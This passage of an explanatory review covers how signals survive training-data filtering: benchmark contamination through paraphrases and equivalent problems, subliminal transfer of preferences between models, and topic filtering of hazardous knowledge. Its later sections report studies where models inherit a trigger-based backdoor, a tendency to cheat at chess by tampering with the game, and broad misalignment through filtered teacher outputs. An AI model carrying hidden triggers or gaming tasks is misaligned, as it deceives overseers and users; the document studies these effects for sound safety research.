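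Later work suggests that larger models do not always infer more. *Latent Taxonomies* (2026) examines whether a model that learns new facts about some members of a category extends them to others. Models with more pretraining did this more. Given the same amount of data, though, larger models did it less, possibly because they memorize the individual facts so quickly that finding the pattern would help little. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) relates the city experiment to the finding that a model fine-tuned to behave in a certain way can describe this behaviour when asked.

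There is also some evidence from pretraining on web text. Wei and colleagues inserted conversations by users with random names, but left out the short descriptions of the characters those users were playing. Given a username, the models did hardly better than chance at picking the right description from ten. Given a description, they picked the right username at most 34% of the time, for conversations that appeared 64 times. This is weaker evidence of inference because at least one description nearly paraphrases its conversation. The user wrote that they hated dancing to country music, and the description read "country music makes me cringe".

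Suppose a developer deletes every statement, in any language, that a coolant leak shut down the reactor. An electricity company's records may still show the plant's output dropping to zero on Tuesday, and a contractor's invoice from Wednesday may list new coolant pipes. Neither document states the fact, but together they make it easy to guess. Under the counterfactual standard, both belong to $C$, the set of texts that carry the signal.

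How much this matters depends on how many such clues there are. Treutlein and colleagues used thousands for each city, all of which GPT-3.5 already knew well, and did not test how few would be enough. It is therefore unknown whether two documents about an obscure reactor could teach a model the cause during training, though it seems unlikely. A model that reasons in writing before it answers may need fewer clues, because it can recall the two documents separately and combine them when asked. For a well-documented fact, the clues may be impossible to remove. Most of the influential sentences that Sindlinger and colleagues found for facts such as Paris being the capital of France named only the city or only the country. Deleting all such sentences would remove most of what the model knows about both.

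## Test questions learned from equivalent problems

Benchmarks give researchers the best way to measure what survives a filter. A benchmark is a finite list of questions, so the developer knows exactly what to remove, and any remaining signal can raise the score. Researchers can also train a model on duplicates of half the questions and use the other half for comparison. Developers who want to remove a fact or a dangerous skill rarely have such a complete list or direct measure.

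The signal here is a method for solving a task. A model can learn it from a problem that shares no wording or facts with the test question, so the relevant duplicates can look very different from the original.

### Rephrased test sets

In an early experiment, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) showed that training on reworded test questions can greatly inflate a model's score. For *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, they had a language model reword benchmark questions until a string filter no longer matched them. In one question, "lay 16 eggs per day" became "produce 16 eggs each day". They then fine-tuned Llama 2, an open model from Meta, on the reworded questions and tested it on the originals. The 13-billion-parameter version's score on GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems, rose from 28.7% to 95.3%.

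On MMLU, the same model's score rose from 54.8% to 85.9%, and training on Chinese translations of the questions raised it to 80.9%. CodeLlama, a related model for code, rose from 36.0% to 81.1% on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems, after training on rewritten Python solutions. Training on solutions translated into C raised its score to only 48.2%.

These figures are close to a worst case because the models trained only on the reworded test set, going through the MMLU questions 16 times. The Hubble models, by contrast, learned nothing measurable from paraphrased MMLU questions mixed into ordinary pretraining data. Every test question had a reworded copy in the training set, so the experiment can't show whether the models learned anything beyond those particular questions.

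Yang and colleagues left open the case of two questions that are not paraphrases but can be solved by the same steps. For example, a GSM8K test question gives Emil's age, states that at 24 he will be half his father's age and twice his brother's, and asks for the sum of the father's and brother's current ages. A training question poses the same problem about Diane, Alex and Allison, with different numbers.

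### Equivalent problems in Olmo 3's data

Spiesberger and colleagues would presumably count this pair as semantic duplicates, since anyone who has learned to solve the training question can solve the test question. They looked for such duplicates in the training data of Olmo 3, which its developers publish in full. They embedded 1% of the pretraining data and all of the data used to fine-tune the Instruct version, about 350 million texts. For each test problem, they took the 100 texts with the most similar embeddings and had a language model judge whether each was a duplicate.

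The researchers found at least one semantic duplicate for all 257 problems they used from MBPP, a benchmark of beginner-level Python exercises. They also found one for 77.5% of 468 problems from CodeForces, a programming competition website. Difficult competition problems were about as likely to have a duplicate as easy ones. When the researchers checked only the closest text for each CodeForces problem, the share fell to 28%, so a larger search would probably find more duplicates.

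Many of these duplicates are far from being paraphrases. The researchers sorted 2,350 of the pairs by how the two problems were related:

| Relation of the training text to the test problem | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly verbatim | 15.3% | 2.2% |
| Paraphrase in the same language | 9.9% | 19.3% |
| Translation into another human or programming language | 1.9% | 8.9% |
| Complementary problem | 1.6% | 4.1% |
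| More general problem | 8.0% | 22.6% |
| Different problem, same algorithm | 63.2% | 42.9% |

One MBPP exercise is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. A training text contains the problem of finding the largest sum of any stretch of a list of integers. Replacing every 0 with +1 and every 1 with −1 turns the first problem into the second. For example, the string 1100010 becomes −1, −1, +1, +1, +1, −1, +1, and the answer to both problems is 3. A programmer who knows the method for sums still has to notice this substitution, so it is debatable whether the training problem is enough to solve the test problem.

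The researchers gave the judge instructions that were looser than their definition. In the final check, they told it to accept a training problem that gives significant insight into a major part of the test problem. The 77.5% is therefore best read as the share of competition problems for which the training data contained substantial help. It undercounts such problems because the researchers searched only a small part of the pretraining data.

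The 100% figure for MBPP is less significant than it seems because some of its exercises are very basic. One exercise is to compute the volume of a sphere, and its duplicate is a one-line C function for the same task. Di, Huang and Zhang (2026) argue in *TRACER* that such tasks appear throughout tutorials and textbooks, and that counting them overstates contamination. Their detection method excludes these tasks and grades each remaining match by how much the two tasks have in common.

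They also hand-labelled 540 pairs of test and training problems that had fairly similar embeddings. The problems came from three coding benchmarks and three fine-tuning datasets. About half the pairs were unrelated. Of the 265 related pairs, 29 were functionally identical, 108 were nearly so, and 128 had different objectives and shared only the underlying logic. Both research groups thus found that much of the overlap is in how the problems are solved.

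### What published filters remove

The filters that developers describe in their reports remove few of these duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues applied a set of these filters to the duplicates they had found. The best single filter removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates. All the filters together removed 10.87% for CodeForces and 0.57% for MBPP. The filters missed so many mostly because only 15% of the CodeForces pairs and 2% of the MBPP pairs were nearly verbatim.

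The researchers also surveyed the reports for nine models, including GPT-3, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Opus 4.5. Every method the reports described in any detail relied on matching strings. The n-grams ranged from 10 tokens for DeepSeek-R1 to 20 for Opus 4.5. Only Google's Gemini 2.5 report mentioned a check for meaning, and it didn't explain how the check worked. Developers may use better methods than they publish, so the removal rates apply to the disclosed filters and may not apply to what the leading companies do now.

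Even a string filter works only if the developer applies it everywhere. At least 49.5% of the 1,000 logic puzzles in the ZebraLogic benchmark appeared word for word in the data for Olmo 3's last stage of training, although the developers used the benchmark to evaluate the model. For larger puzzles, the share was 70% or more. The model's score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during that stage, and Spiesberger and colleagues attribute the rise to these copies. That is plausible, but the model also trained on other reasoning problems during that stage, which may have contributed to the rise.

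Some developers still treat a string check as a guarantee against contamination. *QVAC Genesis III* (2026) presents 159.6 million synthetic documents on science and technology. Its developers found 17 contaminated documents with an n-gram tool and concluded that leakage was negligible, "ensuring that all reported benchmark scores are trustworthy". In those 17 documents, the generating model had repeated questions from GSM8K and MMLU verbatim. That model could presumably also write reworded versions, which an n-gram tool would probably miss.

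Other developers have begun to search for more than exact matches. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) describes a search tool that accepts approximate matches, and lists 36 benchmark questions that only the approximate search flagged. Its developers checked them by hand and confirmed many as semantic contamination. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares all 1,535 of its training tasks with 3,251 test items, using exact matching, near-duplicate search and an assessment of meaning. Such a full comparison is much easier for 1,535 tasks than for a web crawl.

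### Training on duplicates

The presence of duplicates doesn't show that they raise scores. To test whether they do, Spiesberger and colleagues used three benchmarks. For each one, they fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct on duplicates of half the problems, then tested it on both halves.

In MuSR, the model reads a long murder mystery and decides which of two suspects is guilty. MuSR's developers generated each story from a tree of facts, so the researchers could write a new story from the same tree, or change the facts about the innocent suspect without affecting the solution. For MBPP, the researchers paraphrased the exercises and had a model write different programs that passed the same tests. For ZebraLogic, they paraphrased the puzzles, shuffled the clues, or replaced categories such as colours with others such as shapes. A stronger model, usually Anthropic's Claude Opus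 4.5, supplied worked reasoning for the training examples.

As a control, they also fine-tuned the model on texts from Olmo 3's own data that had similar embeddings to the test problems but were not duplicates. In the table, the first figure in a pair is for problems with a duplicate in the training set and the second for held-out problems:

| Fine-tuning data | MuSR | MBPP | ZebraLogic |
|---|---|---|---|
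| None | 66.0% | 46.4% | 36.9% |
| Exact copies | 87.9% / 87.3% | 63.0% / 48.8% | 48.4% / 43.4% |
| Semantic duplicates | about 86–88% / 86–88% | 55.1% / 53.6% | 28–39% / 28–37% |
| Similar texts | 65–69% | 48.8% | 22.9% |

On MuSR, semantic duplicates raised the score by about 20 points, as much as exact copies did. On MBPP, they helped about half as much as exact copies on the problems they duplicated, but three times as much on held-out problems. On ZebraLogic, plain paraphrases worked best but added only 2 points, and duplicates that combined shuffling, substitution and paraphrasing lowered the score by almost 9 points.

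The ZebraLogic result is hard to explain. Olmo 3 had already trained on many of these puzzles, so it may have had little left to learn from paraphrases, but exact copies still added more than 11 points. The form of the answer may matter more. A model can memorize and repeat the solution to a specific puzzle, but this won't help if the training version has shapes where the test has colours. The model would then have to learn to solve the puzzle, which is much harder than choosing between two suspects. But plain paraphrases kept every name and value, so this doesn't explain their weak effect.

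The held-out figures matter most for removal. For a held-out mystery, the duplicates in the training set are other mysteries of the same type. The model improved as much on held-out mysteries as on those it had trained on in another version. The benefit in MuSR therefore came from practice with the type of problem, and having a duplicate of the particular question added nothing measurable. The same is nearly true of semantic duplicates in MBPP, where the two halves differ by 1.5 points. This difference is too small to interpret, because the unmodified model's scores on the two halves already differed by 6 points.

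Deleting every semantic duplicate of one test question could therefore leave the score on that question almost unchanged, as long as duplicates of the other questions stayed in the data.

Training on exact copies doesn't always generalize in this way. In MBPP, it raised the score by 17 points on the copied problems but only 2 on the others. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* describes a similar pattern in pretraining, where models with up to 344 million parameters, trained on copies of a mathematics test, improved through memorization rather than generalization. This resembles the result with the biographies, where a model could only recite facts after exact repetition but could use them after training on varied versions.

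### Duplicates at their natural rate

Fine-tuning on nothing but duplicates is unrealistic, so the researchers estimated how common duplicates are in real data. They sampled 100 texts at random from the 0.1% of the data most similar to each MBPP problem. On average, 40 of them were duplicates, which gives a rate of

$$0.4 \times 0.001 = 0.0004,$$

or 4 in 10,000 training texts for each test problem.

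In the first version of the experiment, the researchers replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples with duplicates of 125 MuSR problems, four per problem. Compared with a model fine-tuned on clean data, Olmo 3 scored about 16 points higher on those problems and 4 points higher on the held-out half. Alibaba's Qwen3 did no better than its clean counterpart on the held-out half. The researchers called the evidence for held-out gains mixed.

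A later version of the paper has clearer results for three models. After ten passes over the data, the scores on held-out problems were:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Clean data | With semantic duplicates | With exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 49.8% | 51.0% | 62.4% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 51.2% | 59.0% | 68.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 55.1% | 63.3% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

Compared with clean data, training on semantic duplicates raised all three models' scores by 10 to 11 points on held-out problems and by 13 to 17 points on the problems that had been duplicated. Most of the gain again came from practice with the type of problem, and only 3 to 6 points came from seeing a version of the particular question.

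The Olmo 3 result is weaker than it looks. After five passes, the clean model scored 57.4% on held-out problems, slightly more than the contaminated one. By the tenth pass, the clean model had fallen to 51.0%, close to the 50% expected from guessing between two suspects, while the contaminated model had risen to 62.4%. More than half of the final gap comes from the clean model's decline. The contaminated model's final score is only 5 points above the clean model's score at five passes. The two Qwen models don't have this problem, because their clean versions improved between the fifth and tenth passes.

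The amount was also probably not natural. The rate comes from MBPP, whose exercises are unusually common in training data, but the researchers applied it to MuSR, for which they had found no duplicates in Olmo 3's data. Because each MuSR duplicate matches only one mystery, while one beginner's program can duplicate several MBPP exercises, murder mysteries made up 5% of the training set, a very large share for such a specialized task.

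The estimate may be too high even for MBPP. A rate of 4 in 10,000 would mean 140,000 duplicates of each exercise among 350 million texts, but the paper's appendix mentions tens to a hundred. The two numbers are hard to reconcile unless the smaller one includes only duplicates among the closest matches that the judge checked.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that a modest number of equivalent problems can raise a score substantially, but poor evidence about how much of any published score is due to them. Olmo 3's results on MBPP are a reason for some caution, since the model had trained on data containing duplicates of every exercise and still failed more than half of them before the extra fine-tuning.

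### How shallow is the generalization?

Spiesberger and colleagues call what the models learned "shallow generalization", meaning improvement that extends to duplicates and to other problems from the same benchmark, but not to the broader ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. They conclude that rising benchmark scores partly reflect the growing supply of benchmark-like text, which they stress makes the gains confounded rather than illusory.

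Showing that the generalization is shallow required benchmarks that measure the same ability with different problems. If the model had become better at solving mysteries, for example, it should also do better on another set of them. After fine-tuning, its scores on one such set, True Detective, stayed between 27.7% and 29.8%, compared with 28.3% before.

But True Detective is very hard. The title of the paper that introduced it describes it as undoable for GPT-3 and challenging for GPT-4. A small model that barely beats guessing could improve considerably at ordinary mysteries without solving any more of True Detective's. The control for ZebraLogic was ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, and a model might become much better at logic puzzles without doing any better on those.

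HumanEval is a much better control for MBPP, since both ask for short Python functions. But training on semantic duplicates of MBPP raised the model's HumanEval score from 55.3% to 67.0%, a larger gain than on MBPP itself, which goes against the argument. The researchers suggest that their duplicates were rich and varied enough to require some real generalization. They had asked for several different solutions to each exercise, with a comment above every line of code. Some MBPP solutions may also be semantic duplicates of HumanEval problems, which would make the gain another case of soft contamination, but the researchers didn't check for this.

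The worked reasoning also makes the MuSR result harder to interpret. Opus 4.5 solves 91.6% of the mysteries, and models trained on its reasoning reached 86–87%. GPT-4.1 mini solves 84.0%, and models trained on its reasoning reached 81–83%. Both groups scored a few points below the model whose reasoning they trained on, so they were probably learning how that stronger model solves mysteries as well as how MuSR's mysteries work. Duplicates found on the web rarely come with such good explanations.

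The similar-text control doesn't rule this out. Olmo 3's data contained nothing resembling a MuSR mystery (the closest texts had a cosine similarity of about 0.4), so the control shows only that fine-tuning on loosely related text doesn't help. To distinguish learning the benchmark's quirks from learning detective skill, the researchers would need mysteries by other authors, with worked reasoning of the same quality, and a test set of moderate difficulty.

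The claim of shallowness is therefore plausible for MuSR, untested for ZebraLogic and doubtful for MBPP. All of the models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, and it is unclear whether much larger models would gain more from equivalent problems or already know how to solve them. There seems to be no independent replication yet.

### Correcting the score

If filters can't remove the duplicates, a developer might instead estimate how much they inflate the score. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, propose deliberately inserting some test questions into the training data at known rates. The developer can then measure how memorized questions differ from clean ones, for example in the loss the model assigns to them, and use this to estimate the probability $m_i$ that the model trained on question $i$. A second predictor estimates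 the probability $c_i$ that a clean model would have answered correctly. If $y_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the corrected score is

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[m_i\,c_i + (1-m_i)\,y_i\big].$$

The formula trusts the model's answer when the question is probably clean and substitutes the prediction when it probably isn't.

Ten inserted examples were enough to calibrate the simplest memorization predictors. They worked almost perfectly for questions that appeared at least 64 times in the training data, but were barely better than guessing for questions that appeared once. They would probably miss most semantic duplicates too, because learning a method from a different problem doesn't teach a model the wording of the test question.

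Outsiders have even less evidence, since most developers don't publish their training data. Song, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, tested 12 models on 100 multiple-choice questions. One copy of each model passed the question to a second copy, which answered it. The first copy either relayed the question faithfully or deleted parts, reworded it and added noise. Ten of the 12 models did better with eight damaged versions of each question than with one faithful version. The researchers suggest that the fragments reactivated memories of contaminated training data.

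A simpler explanation is that eight versions give the model several readings of the question, and different versions may leave out different parts. Using one damaged version is a fairer comparison, and only 5 of the 12 models improved with it. Across all models, 112 wrong answers became right and 150 right answers became wrong. You would expect this from damaging a question, whether or not the model had trained on it.

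### Contamination or ordinary learning?

Some researchers would say there is little here to correct. Wei, Li and colleagues assume that when training on some test questions improves the answers to others, the improvement is part of generalization. People learn to program by doing exercises, and a student who uses a textbook method in an exam isn't cheating. A related view is that developers should train models on every common kind of task, so that few are unfamiliar.

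Spiesberger and colleagues accept that this is a reasonable goal for building useful models, but they reply that people who report scores should then say so, because readers usually take a reasoning benchmark as evidence about unfamiliar problems. They also doubt that even perfect coverage of familiar tasks would equal the ability to handle truly new ones.

Which position makes sense depends on how the score is used. A company that wants a model to write short Python functions has no reason to care that the model practised on similar functions, because its own tasks will be similar too. Someone using MuSR to judge whether a model can reason through any complicated story should care a lot if training on 500 generated mysteries can raise the score by 10 points.

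The counterfactual standard works poorly if we apply it strictly to beginner exercises. The set $C$ for MBPP would include much of the introductory programming material on the web, and a model trained without it might hardly be able to program. Its low score would be free of contamination but would be a poor measure of how well a normally trained model can program. The standard works well for a verbatim copy of a ZebraLogic puzzle with its solution, because deleting the copy has almost no other effect on the model. Most of the duplicates in Olmo 3's data fall between these cases, so a developer has to decide how much of a test question's method a training problem can share before it counts as contamination.

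New questions avoid only part of the problem. Yang and colleagues recommend fresh, one-time exams, such as weekly programming competitions, which can't have leaked into older training data. But a new competition problem may still need the same algorithm as one from years ago, and this was the most common kind of duplicate Spiesberger and colleagues found for CodeForces.

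## Dispositions carried by wording when the content is clean

In the last three sections, the text that restored a signal shared wording, a fact or a solution method with the removed text. A disposition can be restored without that overlap. A developer could delete every sentence about owls and still end up with a model that prefers owls, because another model with that preference wrote some of the remaining text.

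### A preference learned from numbers

Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in July 2025 and named it subliminal learning. They used a system prompt, an instruction that applies to everything a model writes, to tell a "teacher" model to love owls. The teacher then continued lists of random numbers, and the researchers discarded any output that contained anything but numbers. They fine-tuned a second copy of the same model, the "student", on the remaining lists. According to Gisler and colleagues' summary of the work, the student chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the original model did.

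Cloud and colleagues also fine-tuned a teacher to be broadly misaligned. Its students became misaligned too, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations.

### Paraphrases by a biased model

Developers rarely train on lists of random numbers, so Gisler and colleagues used paraphrases in the dolphin experiment described in the first section. The source sentence sets the meaning of a paraphrase, so the teacher model determines only the wording. The researchers started with 1,000 sentences on neutral subjects such as microscopes and software updates. Two versions of GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, paraphrased each sentence 15 or 16 times. Only one version had a system prompt, which instructed it to love a particular animal.

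The researchers kept a paraphrase only if a judge model scored its fidelity above 0.95 out of 1 and it contained no word from a list for that animal. The list for dolphins included "ocean", "dive" and "sonar". They then fine-tuned fresh copies of the model on 10,000 paraphrases from each version and asked each copy 50 questions about its favourite animal, repeating each question 200 times.

For two of the animals, they repeated the experiment with sentences that contradicted the teacher's preference, such as a claim that dolphins are "vicious bullies". The table gives how often the students named the animal:

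| Animal | Source sentences | Neutral teacher | Animal-loving teacher | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | Neutral | 34.0% | 53.1% | 19 |
| Eagle | Neutral | 18.9% | 30.1% | 11 |
| Owl | Neutral | 13.4% | 16.9% | 4 (not significant) |
| Elephant | Neutral | 8.8% | 11.4% | 3 |
| Wolf | Neutral | 3.4% | 5.5% | 2 |
| Dolphin | Hostile | 34.4% | 52.5% | 18 |
| Eagle | Hostile | 13.5% | 26.3% | 13 |

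Hostile sentences transmitted the preference about as well as neutral ones. Frequent mentions of the animal don't explain this, because the neutral teacher's paraphrases of the same hostile sentences didn't significantly change the students' preferences.

Gisler and colleagues also tried dogs and flies in an earlier draft, using a different paraphrasing instruction, and neither preference transferred. The small effects for elephants and wolves are less certain than they look, because the researchers calculated significance from the variation between questions, not between training runs. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that results with number lists depend heavily on the random seed used to generate the data. The dolphin and eagle effects are more convincing, since both appeared with two separate sets of sentences.

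Some trace of the preference might have remained in the paraphrases' meaning. A second judge rejected 1–2% of the paraphrases that the first had accepted. Among the rejected hostile ones from animal-loving teachers, the researchers found nine that softened or reversed the criticism, including one that changed "brutal predators" to "fierce hunters". They also found that the dolphin-loving teacher used "wave" five times and "enjoy" eight times, while the neutral teacher used each word once. Every use of "wave" fitted its sentence. The difference in "enjoy" might suggest a warmer tone, although a few such gaps will appear by chance among thousands of words.

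Gisler and colleagues accept that they can't rule out subtle differences in meaning, and no human checked the paraphrases systematically. Nine softened sentences seem too few to explain the result, but both judges could have missed a very slight slant across thousands of paraphrases.

### One direction in the model's activations

A possible mechanism comes from Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. A steering vector is a fixed vector that researchers add to a model's activations, its internal state as it processes text, to shift its behaviour. Blank and colleagues argue that telling a model to love cats has much the same effect as adding such a vector, and that the student learns a similar one. They measured the two vectors as average differences in activations:

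$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h_{\text{ref}}(s_{\text{trait}}, x) - h_{\text{ref}}(s_{\text{neutral}}, x)\big],$$

$$v_{\text{student}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h_{\text{student}}(s_{\text{neutral}}, x) - h_{\text{ref}}(s_{\text{neutral}}, x)\big].$$

Here $h_{\text{ref}}$ and $h_{\text{student}}$ are the activations of the original model and the student, $s$ is the system prompt, and $x$ is a request to continue a list of numbers. The first vector is the shift that the cat prompt causes, and the second is the shift that fine-tuning causes. The two became closely aligned during fine-tuning, but their cosine similarity stayed at about 0.1 for a student trained on lists from an unbiased teacher.

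To test whether this direction is sufficient, the researchers removed the cat prompt and added $v_{\text{teacher}}$ to the model while it wrote number lists. Students trained on those lists came to prefer cats. To test whether it is necessary, they kept the prompt but removed the direction from the teacher's activations, and the resulting lists had almost no effect on students. Adding $v_{\text{student}}$ to the original model produced the preference without any fine-tuning, and resetting the student's activations along that direction to their original values removed over half of the preference. The results also held for code and for paraphrases by a tiger-loving version of Llama 3.1, which independently supports Gisler and colleagues' finding.

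This explains how numbers can carry a preference for cats. Adding the vector makes the model favour cats, but it also slightly changes which numbers the model picks, in ways specific to that model. Filtering removes any mention of cats but leaves the number choices. The student can predict those choices better by shifting its own activations in the same direction, which also makes it favour cats. Adding $v_{\text{teacher}}$ to the original model improved its predictions of the lists about a third as much as the full cat prompt did. Each list's gradient pushes the student only slightly in this direction, but the pushes are consistent enough to add up.

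The account is incomplete, because a preference can pass to a student model even when its vector is weak. Blank and colleagues found that an animal preference usually passed only if its vector could produce the preference when added directly. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the vectors for rabbits and frogs had no effect, and neither preference reached a student. But Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, got both to pass strongly in the same model by changing the training settings.

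### Shared base models and training settings

If the number choices are peculiar to one model, a different model should learn little from them. Blank and colleagues found that a student built on the teacher's own base model named cats 67.7% of the time, up from 2.0% before training. Students of four other sizes from the same Qwen family gained at most 0.7 points. Transfer between Qwen and OLMo also failed in both directions.

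With much more data, a weak preference does transfer to a different model family. Feng and colleagues trained a Llama model on a million lists written by a Qwen model with a preference for cats. The Llama model then named cats in a few percent of its answers, compared with none out of 1,000 before training. A Qwen student trained on the same lists named cats in 57–80% of its answers.

Dispositions seem to cross between models more easily through ordinary prose. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports transfer between different models that survived even when another model paraphrased every text. Leftover meaning may explain much of this. In the released data for a preference for Catholicism, Feng and colleagues found a suggestive word, such as "grace" or "reverence", in about one text in 200. A stricter judge rejected about half of a sample of the texts with such words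 but only 2% of the others. Students trained on a new dataset filtered by that judge named Catholicism about half as often. A better content filter can therefore help when some of the signal is still in the meaning.

Researchers have also disagreed about which training methods allow the effect. Most experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small added matrices instead of all the model's weights. Nief and colleagues found no transfer when they trained all the weights, and concluded that subliminal learning was an artifact of LoRA. Feng and colleagues showed that full fine-tuning failed partly because there was too little data. With 25,800 lists, a student trained with the smallest LoRA matrices named cats 87% of the time, and a fully fine-tuned one only 3%. With 500,000 lists, the fully fine-tuned student also acquired the preference strongly, but repeating a small set of lists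 did not have the same effect as adding new ones.

A test can easily miss the trait because a student may show it much more under some prompts than others. Nief and colleagues trained a student that named wolves 50% of the time under the system prompt used in training, but only 13% of the time with an empty system prompt. Feng and colleagues' students answered "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal in one word, yet mentioned the expected animal in answers to everyday questions.

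All of these experiments fine-tuned a finished language model. Pretraining starts from random weights, so a new model doesn't share a trained base with the models that wrote its synthetic text. Wording therefore probably carries dispositions much more weakly in pretraining, though leftover meaning could still have an effect. The clearest risk is to developers who fine-tune a model on text written by another version of it.

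### Backdoors, cheating and skills

A preference for dolphins is harmless, so researchers have tested whether more serious traits pass the same way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher with a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present. The teacher answered in French if a question contained a female name. Students trained on the teacher's number lists answered 23.5% of such questions in French, and none of the others.

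Another experiment used a teacher steered to cheat at a chess game it could win only by tampering with the game. Students trained on this teacher's number lists tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Students of teachers without the trait did so in at most 7.3%, so training on numbers alone doesn't explain the increase.

In both experiments, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next tokens, which contain far more information than the text. When Dubiński and colleagues used only the text, the backdoor needed 4.5 million lists instead of 90,000 and peaked at 17%. They didn't report a text-only version of the chess experiment.

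Text alone was enough to pass a skill from one model to another. Researchers trained a teacher to count letters, had it answer 11,000 unrelated instructions, and removed anything about counting or spelling. A student trained on the remaining answers improved from 27.3% to 44.1% at letter counting, or to 59.8% when only part of each model's weights was trained. The best single steering vector reached 48.8%, but it failed completely on counts higher than those in its training data, where the stronger student got 11.1% right. A single direction may therefore be enough to carry a preference but not a skill.

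The evidence on whether general misalignment can be transmitted is mixed. Cloud and colleagues transmitted it, but in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) could not do so reliably in models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

### Remedies

An obvious remedy is to have an unrelated model rewrite the text, which should replace the teacher's peculiar word choices. Paraphrasing didn't stop the transfer in *Phantom Transfer*, but if leftover meaning carried that preference, a faithful paraphrase would have preserved it. The remedy might work better on data like Gisler and colleagues', but they tested only one model as both teacher and student. The rewriting model could also introduce dispositions of its own, especially if it shares a base with the student. Yanagisawa and colleagues tested paraphrasing, with inconsistent results,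 but they reworded only the prompts, not the teacher's answers.

Of the remedies tested, the most effective was a training penalty for moving the student's predictions away from the original model's. The penalty stayed at full strength for the first of three passes over the data and was then reduced to zero. With maths solutions as the training text, it cut the average rise in the probability of naming the teacher's animal from 3.3 to 0.9 points. The students' maths accuracy still rose by 22.2 points, compared with 23.0 without the penalty. Applying the penalty only at the end of training worked less well.

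This seems to contradict Feng and colleagues, who found that restricting how far training changes a model makes transfer stronger. In one case, a penalty on the size of the weight changes raised a student's preference for cats from 0% to 78%. Yanagisawa and colleagues instead penalized copying the teacher's number choices, which a student can still do with only a small change to its weights. But this difference may not fully explain the results, because Feng and colleagues also saw stronger transfer with a penalty on changed predictions when they trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Until someone compares both penalties in the same experiment, developers shouldn't assume that cautious fine-tuning prevents transfer.

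Other proposals go beyond examining individual texts. *Defense via Consensus* (2026) suggests training on the output of several teachers. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) inspect the trained student instead. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, they identified the trait from the weights of nearly every student they tested.

### Why comparing texts does not find the trait

The signal consists of small shifts in word choice across thousands of texts, and it mainly affects student models that share the teacher's base model. String matching can't find it, because a dolphin-loving model's paraphrase of a sentence about microscopes need not share any words with a text about dolphins. Matching by meaning also fails, because the biased and neutral paraphrases both mean the same as the source sentence.

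Under the counterfactual standard, the set $C$ of texts that carry the signal could therefore include everything the teacher wrote, on any subject. A developer can identify those texts only by knowing which model wrote each one. Gisler and colleagues suggest keeping records of this and testing the teacher directly for unwanted traits. A few questions would probably reveal a preference for dolphins but could easily miss a backdoor whose trigger the developer doesn't know.

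## Filtering hazardous knowledge by topic

To keep a model from learning much about biological weapons, developers use another model, called a classifier, to estimate the probability that each training text is about that subject, and they remove every text that scores above some threshold. They have no list of texts to match, because the information may be spread across thousands of papers, lecture notes and forum posts, each worded differently.

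A classifier flags a text by its topic, without comparing it with an original, so rewording alone shouldn't get the text past it. If a developer wants to remove everything about reactor accidents, a good classifier would flag the reactor sentence, the version with "closed" and the paraphrase about leaking coolant, because all three are plainly about a reactor accident. It would also flag reports of accidents that the developer has never heard of.

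The filter misses text that the classifier doesn't recognize as part of the subject. Some of this text has unusual wording or is in another language, and some is a short passage in a document about something harmless. A few texts, such as the electricity company's output records, help a model infer a fact they never state.

Companies already filter by topic. According to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), OpenAI wrote in the model card for its open-weight model that it had filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge. But O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the leading developers who mentioned such filtering had explained precisely how they did it, how much they removed, or how they tested the result. Most of the public evidence on topic filtering comes from a few experiments.

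### The residual dose

Suppose a training set contains $N$ documents on the subject, and the classifier's recall, the share of them that it removes, is $r$. The number left in the data is

$$N(1-r).$$

With 10,000 documents and a recall of 95%, 500 remain. This is the residual dose.

How much a model can learn from 500 documents depends on how many of them state the same fact. If a classifier with 95% recall misses documents at random, a fact that appears in ten original documents has a $1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%$ chance of surviving in at least one. For a fact that appears in 100 documents, the chance is over 99%, and five of those documents survive on average. Five varied biographies were enough for Allen-Zhu and Li's model to answer questions about a person, although it read each of them about a hundred times. The filter can therefore remove most obscure facts while leaving several accounts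 of each well-known one.

Misses are unlikely to be random, though. Suppose that 400 of the 10,000 documents are in German, and that the classifier catches 99% of the English ones and none of the German ones. Its overall recall is still 95%, but that figure doesn't show that 400 of the 496 remaining documents are in German. Information reported mainly in German survives almost untouched, and a multilingual model may be able to use it when answering in English.

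The developer can raise recall by lowering the threshold, but this also removes more harmless text and so lowers the filter's precision, the share of removed texts that were on the subject.

### A two-stage filter for biology

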